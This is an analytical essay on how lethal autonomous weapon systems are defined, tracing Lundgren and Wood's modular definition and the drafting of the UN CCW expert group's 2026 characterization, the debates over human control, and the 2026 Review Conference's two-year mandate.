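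Even a weapon that does change its own rules is not necessarily unlawful. The second munition has only four possible thresholds: 0.90, 0.85, 0.80 and 0.75. A reviewer could test all four, measure how often the munition mistakes a tractor for a tank at each, and reject it if the rate at 0.75 was too high. Without the lower limit of 0.75, the threshold would keep falling until the munition attacked something, however little the target resembled a tank.

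Lundgren and Wood's argument is much stronger for a weapon whose learning has no such limits. Taddeo and Blanchard themselves quote a 2017 report in which the UN Institute for Disarmament Research warns that a system that keeps learning after deployment is no longer the one people tested.

### A basic definition with blanks to fill in

Lundgren and Wood propose a basic definition that closely follows the Pentagon's and lets people add terms for particular purposes. They define an autonomous weapon system as a "machine-based" weapon system that, "if properly functioning" and once activated, can identify, select and engage targets without human input at the time.

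The word "machine-based" excludes soldiers and army dogs. Both also select and engage targets, so the American wording could cover them if read very literally. The phrase "if properly functioning" means that a broken autonomous weapon still counts as one, so a rule about such weapons still applies when a sensor fails. The phrase also seems to exclude a weapon that attacks without approval only because a fault has disabled its approval switch. The basic definition is still broad and probably covers mines, and Lundgren and Wood intend it only for the most general norms.

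For anything more specific, they offer modules. These are the four that they consider most important:

| Module | What the drafter specifies | Possible entry for the munition with the fixed threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Level of autonomy | "Level *n*" | Depends on the scale |
| Functions | Which tasks the machine performs without human input | Finding, tracking and engaging |
| Lethality | Whether the designers meant it to be lethal or less lethal | Lethal, since tanks have crews |
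| Target type | People or equipment | Equipment |

Lundgren and Wood suggest describing the functions using the US military's six steps of an attack: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Which of these steps the machine performs alone matters a great deal. A machine that follows a target a person has already identified raises fewer problems than one that finds the target and then hands it over. They also discuss narrower features a drafter might add, such as whether the weapon can move, operates in a swarm, or attacks computer networks.

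The entry for lethality refers to design because almost any weapon can kill in some circumstances, and an explosive aimed only at equipment may kill nobody. Target type is often more informative than lethality. A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles raises fewer moral and legal problems than one that shoots at people, even if both run the same software.

Lundgren and Wood's module for adding functions can widen the class of autonomous weapons as well as narrow it, which they probably did not intend. The module replaces "can identify, select, and engage targets" with "can execute functions *x*, *y*, *z*". If a drafter enters only "track", the definition covers a missile that follows a ship a commander has chosen, though the basic definition does not. Keeping the original phrase and listing the functions after it would prevent this.

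### What "level *n*" leaves open

The blank for the level of autonomy is harder to fill, because *n* has no meaning until somebody chooses a scale. Lundgren and Wood describe autonomy as a continuum from purely mechanical devices to full moral agents, and refer readers to several existing scales without choosing one. Hepworth and colleagues likewise report that most of the literature treats autonomy as a spectrum, but that there is no accepted standard for objectively determining whether a weapon is fully autonomous.

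The choice of scale can reverse which weapon ranks as more autonomous. On a literal reading of Sharkey's scale, the mine is at level 5 of 5 because it attacks without any human involvement, and Phalanx is at level 4 when a supervisor has a few seconds to stop it. On the Hamburg scale of system intelligence, the mine is at level 1 of 7 and Phalanx is again at level 4. A treaty banning weapons with "autonomy of level 5 or higher" would ban the mine and permit Phalanx under Sharkey's scale, but permit both under the Hamburg scale. Drafters could agree on the level and still disagree about whether to measure the human's role or the machine's intelligence.

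Schraagen would give up sharp categories. He argues that every current weapon has only "bounded autonomy", because people set the limits within which it selects and attacks targets when they program the target criteria and plan the mission. In his view, a loitering munition that searches for any radar differs only in degree from a missile aimed at one ship. He is right that both depend on human decisions before launch, but the difference in degree can be large, as the Harpy shows.

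Lundgren and Wood can defend the blank by saying that different purposes call for different scales. An engineer planning tests may need to know how a machine handles unfamiliar surroundings, while a lawyer may need to know whether anyone can stop an attack. For Lundgren and Wood, a blank that each author must fill by naming a scale is better than the word "autonomous" alone, which leaves the choice unstated. They also want people who draft definitions to be open about their political aims.

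Writing "level *n*" works for researchers, who can each use the scale that suits them, but governments negotiating a treaty need a single text, so it only postpones their disagreement until they have to fill in the number. The modules for functions and target type are more useful for a treaty because drafters can complete them in ordinary words. For example, a rule against weapons that find, choose and attack people without human input at the time would not need to specify a level of autonomy.

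## The United Nations text of 2026

The governments that discuss autonomous weapons in Geneva did not define them by levels of autonomy. On 4 September 2026, the CCW's Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) adopted a report by consensus, and paragraph 25 characterizes a lethal autonomous weapon system by what it can do without a person. Earlier drafts of this characterization set no minimum for the machine's sophistication, although several of the rules that follow it depend on how the machine decides. UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists the report as document CCW/GGE.1/2026/3. The report is not a treaty, and the group's task was to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument" without deciding whether the instrument would be binding.

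The chair, the Dutch diplomat Robert in den Bosch, worked from a "rolling text", a draft he introduced in 2024 and kept revising as governments commented. He called paragraph 25 a "working characterization", which made it more acceptable to governments that expected to reopen it later.

The United Nations' published transcripts of these meetings come from speech-recognition software and are not official records. Their mistakes can reverse a speaker's meaning. In the transcript of 31 August, the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), Mexico appears to propose that a weapon belongs to the class when people have chosen its target, but the delegate evidently meant that it does not.

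### Which tasks, and without whom

In the version of 18 December 2025, the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), an autonomous weapon is a functionally integrated combination of weapons and technological components that "can identify, select, and engage a target". It does this "without intervention by a human operator in the execution of these tasks". The wording changed several times before and after that:

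| Date | Main changes to the characterization |
|---|---|
| May 2025 | "Identify" goes out, which leaves "select and engage"; the person is a "human user" |
| December 2025 | "Identify" comes back; "human operator" replaces "human user"; a passage defining "lethal" goes out |
| June 2026 | The person is "a human operating the system"; a weapon is outside the class if people have already determined its specific target |
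| 31 August 2026 | The chair adds "lethal force" and "the moment of engagement" |
| 4 September 2026 | The words "is capable of" govern the paragraph; the chair records how to read it |

Varella (2025), in *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 4*, describes governments still arguing over "identify" in September 2025, and Acheson (2026), in *CCW Report, Vol. 14, No. 1*, lists its return among the chair's changes that December. Because "and" joins the verbs, each is a separate condition, and adding one can only make the class smaller. A government could argue that the Harpy falls outside the class because engineers identified the enemy's radars when they stored the signals in its memory. Sub-paragraph (a) of the December text rules out most of that argument, since a weapon still belongs to the class if a person has set the parameters of its targets.

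Aurel Sari, a law professor, thinks the group should have gone back to "select and engage". In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), he argues that identifying and selecting a target each involve several steps, which can be divided between people and machines. Even with a fully autonomous weapon, people choose the criteria, build the profile that the weapon compares with its sensor readings, and decide how close the match must be. He would let "select" also cover identification, so that nobody could exclude a weapon from the definition by giving one small task to a person.

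That wording would be safer, but the third verb causes few problems as long as the sentence about target parameters stays next to it. The "and" also makes the definition narrower than Taddeo and Blanchard's "identify, select or attack".

The change from "user" to "operator" narrows whose input counts. A commander who decides to send a weapon could count as its user, but its operator is normally whoever is running it at the time. "A human operating the system", the 2026 wording that Sari (2026) quotes, depends even less on job title. The test in the opening sentence is therefore only whether a person running the weapon intervenes while it finds and attacks a target. Orders that a general gave a week earlier don't count as intervention, but they can count under sub-paragraph (a), which by August 2026 concerned everyone "planning, deciding upon, or carrying out the attack".

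The phrase "functionally integrated" caused a smaller dispute. Mexico wanted it because a weapon's parts need not be physically joined. For example, a launcher might stand in a field while its targeting computer is in a van. The United States proposed a clearer phrase, and on 31 August the chair settled on parts that "operate together". According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, Australia understood that the text was not meant to cover decision-support software that supplies information to an autonomous weapon. Lavender would fall outside the text anyway, as long as an officer had to approve each strike.

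### The place of "lethal"

The word "lethal" comes from the group's mandate, and it has never fitted the law very well, because humanitarian law protects civilians from injury as well as death. On 31 August Panama's delegate described a civilian who loses a limb to an autonomous weapon but survives, and asked whether that weapon would now fall outside the text. The compromise of December 2025 kept "lethal" in the name and added sub-paragraph (b), which keeps a weapon in the class even if people can use it without killing anyone, for example to destroy equipment.

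South Korea suggested adding "with lethal force", or words about causing a person's death, to the opening sentence. Australia supported "with lethal force", explaining that a weapon would need to be capable of lethal force to count, but would still count when its owners used it in some other way. Ireland and Panama thought the addition would upset the compromise, and New Zealand worried that it would make the class too narrow. The chair added "lethal force" that afternoon because some delegations would not accept the paragraph without it.

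On 4 September, hours before the adoption, he recorded how the group understood the paragraph. According to an unofficial United Nations transcript, he said the words "is capable of" govern everything after them, "including the manner of engagement". The last phrase presumably refers to lethal force and supports the Australian reading. On that reading, a munition that could kill a tank's crew is in the class even when somebody sends it against empty tanks. A jammer that picks its own target radars is probably outside the class, although the Pentagon's directive covers it and Lundgren and Wood wanted a basic definition that covers both lethal and non-lethal weapons. The jammer would be excluded because it is non-lethal, regardless of who chooses the target or how well the machine chooses.

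### Capability instead of design

India wanted to replace "can" with "designed to". Ireland called this another loophole. Under India's wording, a manufacturer could keep a drone outside the definition by declaring that it had designed the drone to wait for an operator's confirmation, even if it had left a search mode in the software.

The group did not adopt the Indian proposal. The chair recorded that the characterization depends only on what a system can do, not on its primary function or the purpose its engineers designed it for. An air-defence gun is therefore not excluded merely because its makers meant it to protect a ship. Czechia had warned on 31 August against wording that automatically covers missile defences and the active protection systems on vehicles. The December text left room for excluding "certain types of systems" later, so governments can still negotiate a written exemption.

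A definition based on capability also covers weapons whose owners never let them choose a target. The British government raised this objection, among others, to the definition that the House of Lords proposed in 2023. The UN wording narrows this coverage by excluding attacks in which people have determined the specific target. But the exclusion depends on who chose the target in a given attack, not the test of capability used in the opening sentence.

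The Hornet drone is hard to classify under this text. It can reportedly find and attack a truck by itself, which makes it an autonomous weapon. When its operator instead places a cursor on a truck and confirms, a person has determined the target, which seems to exclude it. The chair asked delegations to read the sentences together, but he did not discuss weapons with two modes. The Hornet's class would otherwise change from flight to flight, so the most sensible solution is probably to treat it as an autonomous weapon for purposes such as testing and legal review, and to apply the rules on autonomous attacks only to flights on which nobody chose the target.

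### A chosen group and a class of targets

The exclusion was new in 2026. The December 2025 text contained only the sentence that keeps a weapon in the class when a person has set its target parameters. By the summer, sub-paragraph (a) had a second sentence, which excludes a weapon if the people responsible for the attack have determined the specific target or group of targets. The first sentence still keeps a weapon in the class even if people have determined a set of potential targets or their characteristics.

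Whether the definition covers a weapon depends on the difference between a "set of potential targets" and a "specific group of targets", which the chair's statement of 4 September explains. A specific group is one that the personnel have determined, such as a particular formation they have identified. If the system determines which objects to attack within a category or class, the first sentence applies and the definition still covers the weapon.

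A homing missile that a commander fires at four warships sailing together falls outside the characterization because she has identified the formation, even though nobody chose which ship the missile would hit. A Harpy falls within it because the crew chooses a class of target, by giving the munition an area and a library of radar signals, and the munition selects which transmitting radar to attack. The American glossary makes almost the same distinction.

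Several delegations wanted a stricter exclusion. Bangladesh, Colombia, Panama and the Red Cross preferred "a group of specific targets" to "a specific group of targets". Bangladesh argued that this wording would require people to determine each target within the group. In den Bosch replied that the word "group" would then be superfluous, since the text could refer to specific targets.

He was right about the grammar, but the order of the words could change the result. Suppose a neutral tanker joins the four warships after the missile's launch. The commander determined "that formation", and the tanker is now sailing in it. The tanker is at least arguably one of the targets she determined under the chair's wording, but it could not be one under the wording that Bangladesh preferred. The law would still forbid her to attack a neutral tanker, so the choice of wording affects only whether the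 missile counts as an autonomous weapon.

Ireland feared that the exclusion would cover weapons that operate for a long time or travel far, because an operator's assessment of a target becomes less reliable with time and distance. Brazil proposed a reference to the moment and circumstances of the attack. On 31 August the chair added "the moment of engagement" to account for weapons that lie dormant for a long time.

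One such weapon might wait on the seabed outside a port with orders to sink a particular frigate whenever it next sails. People have determined the target, but the frigate may sail three months later with prisoners of war on board. If the exclusion requires people to determine the moment as well as the target, this weapon stays in the class. So does a group of drones that receives an approved target and selects when to strike, as software from the Ukrainian company Swarmer reportedly allows. The chair's statement on the last day dealt with groups of targets but did not explain the moment of engagement.

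### Human judgment and control

The characterization only determines which weapons the other paragraphs cover. The most contested of those paragraphs concern the human's part. The rolling text of November 2024, which Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* summarises, contained a ban on using these weapons without context-appropriate human control and judgement. By December 2025 this had become a statement that "context-appropriate human judgement and control is needed" so that the use and effects of the weapons comply with international law. States "should" then ensure it through five measures:

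1. People operate the weapon under a responsible chain of command, and a human assesses the legal obligations.
2. The people responsible can anticipate and control its effects, partly by limiting the types of target, the duration, the area and the number of attacks.
3. The weapon can't significantly change its mission parameters by itself.
4. Somebody can deactivate it in time, or it can destroy, deactivate or neutralise itself.
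5. It operates within a defined perimeter and attacks only military objects.

None of these requires a person to approve individual strikes. The fourth doesn't require that the weapon be recallable, since a munition that destroys itself when its fuel runs low would satisfy it. China's 2022 paper was stricter, requiring that people be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time. Most of what the December text calls control is what Scherer calls direction, the decisions people make before an attack. The fifth measure is more demanding than it looks, because "military objects", read literally, would exclude enemy soldiers.

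The phrase changed again in September 2026. On the last day Türkiye referred to "control and human judgment". The chair seems to have used the same words a week later, although the unofficial transcript of that meeting, the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*, has the garbled "controlling human judgment". In the older order "human" describes both nouns, but in the newer one it may describe only "judgment", so a government could argue that an automatic device, such as software that keeps a drone inside its search area, supplies the control. The newer order also accommodates the United States, which had long preferred "judgment" to "control", while keeping the word its critics wanted.

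Neither speaker repeated the older demand for "meaningful" human control. Two organisations held an event about this trend during the session. UNODA's programme lists the event, whose title refers to the "Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

### Who checks the individual target

The law of armed conflict requires those who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. Sari divides this duty into four parts: gathering information, judging its reliability, deciding how the law classifies the object it describes, and confirming that the object about to be hit is the one described. People can do all four before launch if they have chosen a specific target, but if they have chosen only a class of targets, the last part must wait until the weapon has found a possible target. Enemy rocket launchers are lawful targets, for instance, but a person or machine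 must still confirm that the vehicle in view is a launcher and not, in Sari's example, an ice-cream van.

According to the Lieber Institute piece, the Red Cross insists in its recent position paper that humans make the legal assessments and cannot delegate them to machines. Since nobody intervenes after activation, users must satisfy themselves beforehand that every strike the weapon could make would be lawful, wherever and whenever it occurred. The Red Cross therefore wants strict limits on targets, area and duration.

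Sari objects that there is nothing to classify at the moment of activation, because the weapon has not found its target yet. He argues that if humans had to complete every assessment before activation, no autonomous weapon could be lawful, which the Red Cross itself does not claim. His objection goes too far, because a commander who knows that every radar transmitting in a stretch of desert belongs to the enemy's air defences has in effect checked whichever one the Harpy hits. The objection is much stronger for a busy road, where the vehicles change every few minutes.

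It also suggests that the exclusion depends, oddly, on how much the commander knows. The more she knows about what is in the area, the closer she comes to having determined a specific group of targets, and once she has, the weapon is no longer autonomous in the UN sense. The class therefore consists mainly of attacks in which the user knows less.

For the remaining checks, Sari sees three possibilities. The weapon can return the decision to a person, which is slow and defeats much of the weapon's purpose. It can make the assessment itself, though it is widely agreed that current systems cannot weigh civilian harm against military advantage. Or it can break off the attack whenever it meets a situation it was not built to assess. The third option is the least technically demanding, but the weapon still has to recognise such a situation.

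### Where the machine's decision-making returns

Rules based on this characterization therefore have to take a weapon's sophistication into account, even though the characterization itself does not. The SPICE-250, an Israeli weapon that Sari compares with the Harpy, learns the features of certain types of target before a strike and matches them with its camera images. When used to find targets within a class, both weapons fall under the UN wording in the same way. But the Harpy looks for a radar signal, while the SPICE-250 has to identify targets by their appearance, so the ice-cream van is a much bigger problem for it.

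Several provisions set requirements that an inspector can't check by asking whether a person has to press a button. The December 2025 text prohibits the use of an autonomous weapon if people cannot anticipate and limit its effects as humanitarian law requires. It also says states should test the weapon in realistic simulations, reduce bias in its data, and review any later modification that significantly affects how it identifies, selects or engages targets. The June 2026 version added a requirement that these functions be adequately predictable, reliable, traceable and explainable.

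Under the December text, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its mission parameters without human intervention, "including through real-time machine learning". A weapon learns in real time if it keeps adjusting itself during a mission, instead of using only what it learned in training. China had counted a weapon as autonomous only if it learned this way. The UN text doesn't require learning in its definition, and instead treats it as something for states to restrict.

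The two loitering munitions described earlier, one with a fixed threshold and one that can lower its threshold from 0.90 to as little as 0.75, show how the limit might work. Both select targets within a class, so both are autonomous weapons in the UN sense. The first complies with the limit, but the second may not. It doesn't learn, but the word "including" extends the limit beyond machine learning, and lowering the threshold to 0.75 may well be a significant change. Its owner could reply that a programmer authorised all four thresholds before launch, and that the munition only operated within its parameters and never changed them.

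Türkiye adopted a similar reading on 4 September. It said that paragraph 36D does not rule out autonomous functions, including for navigation and self-protection, within mission parameters that a human being has previously authorised. The text evidently still contained a limit of this kind a few hours before its adoption. Türkiye's statement doesn't mention machine learning, so it leaves open whether the adopted paragraph still names it. The December wording already covered any significant change to the parameters, however the machine made it, so whether machine learning is named matters less than Türkiye's reading. If "parameters" can mean a range wide enough to cover almost anything the machine might do, the limit restricts very little.

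### What governments accepted

Consensus on the report required some governments to drop important provisions and others to attach reservations. The December 2025 text had a paragraph telling states to refrain from manufacturing, acquiring, stockpiling or transferring autonomous weapons that nobody could use lawfully, but the chair removed it from his draft of 3 September. The United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026), another unofficial transcript, records that some delegations rejected "shall" as treaty language, while the chair feared that "should" would weaken duties that states already have.

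Austria, which wanted a binding protocol, regretted the deletion. In September it told the meeting preparing the Review Conference that the result was well below its expectations, partly because a few delegations had introduced fundamental changes at the last minute. It still supported the report as a basis for negotiating a treaty, and argued that another round of discussion alone would not settle the remaining issues.

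Russia supported the same report for nearly the opposite reason. According to the transcript of that meeting, it wanted the group to remain "a forum for discussions", considered existing humanitarian law sufficient, and saw no convincing case for new prohibitions or restrictions. It also expected autonomous weapons to reduce harm. Russia agreed that human control is important but wanted each state to decide its form. On that view, a government could comply with the control paragraph by following its existing practice.

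During the drafting of paragraph 25, the United States proposed replacing "human" with "human being". Japan's delegate recalled that the United States also wanted to add "including by setting criteria to engage a target" to sub-paragraph (a). Depending on the sentence they were placed in, those words could have excluded the Harpy, whose crew sets such criteria, but the chair's recorded reading rules that out. The United States and Russia both opposed binding rules, according to the Swiss broadcaster RTS, as cited in Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

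Türkiye, which builds the Kargu-2, put the most detailed reservations on record. According to the unofficial United Nations transcript, it accepted the text only on the understanding that it creates no new legal obligations and is not a step towards a binding instrument. Türkiye said references to control and human judgment should not require "constant direct human control" in every phase of a weapon's use. It also rejected any duty to share source code or training data. Without these, outsiders would find it hard to check whether a weapon is predictable or keeps to its parameters.

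The Red Cross has no vote because it is not a state, but its proposals shaped much of the debate. It wants to prohibit unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that target people. The UN text falls short of both prohibitions. It has no outright ban on attacking people with autonomous weapons, and its main prohibitions mostly restate what humanitarian law already forbids.

Two other governments, Britain and China, had moved further on the definition than on the law. Britain had refused in 2024 to adopt any definition, yet it "warmly" welcomed a consensus report that contains one. China also welcomed the report, although its own five characteristics of 2018 would exclude both the Harpy and any air-defence gun with a stop button. The UN wording covers the Harpy and, unless governments agree on an exemption, the gun. Neither government gave up its own position by welcoming the report, because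 the UN characterization leaves room for future changes. But both accepted, at least for the next round of talks, a definition that covers weapons already in service.

### Two more years

The GGE's report left the next step to the CCW's Seventh Review Conference, which met in Geneva for five days in November 2026. Stop Killer Robots had counted over 70 states ready to negotiate on the basis of the rolling text, 66 of them parties to the convention. Those 66 are just over half of the 128 parties, but the CCW decides by consensus. *Nations agree to extend talks on AI killer robots* (2026), an Associated Press report published by WFTV, reports that before the conference Austria, Belgium, Brazil, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed opening negotiations.

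They did not succeed. The conference's Swiss president said some delegations objected to the word "negotiate". On 21 November the parties agreed instead that the group would "elaborate" an instrument within two years. (RTS gave the verb as "develop", probably a difference of translation.) According to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called this a "significant achievement" and said the path to a legally binding instrument was still open. Stop Killer Robots called it a "watered-down mandate".

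The word "elaborate" goes further than the previous mandate, which only required the group to formulate elements of an instrument, but it leaves open whether the result will be legally binding. The Red Cross regretted the lack of a clear mandate to negotiate binding rules, and noted that 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument the month before, in a UN General Assembly committee. Under the new mandate, according to Anews, the group will also make recommendations on the instrument's legal nature, including whether it should become a binding protocol to the CCW. Any one of the 128 parties can block such a protocol.
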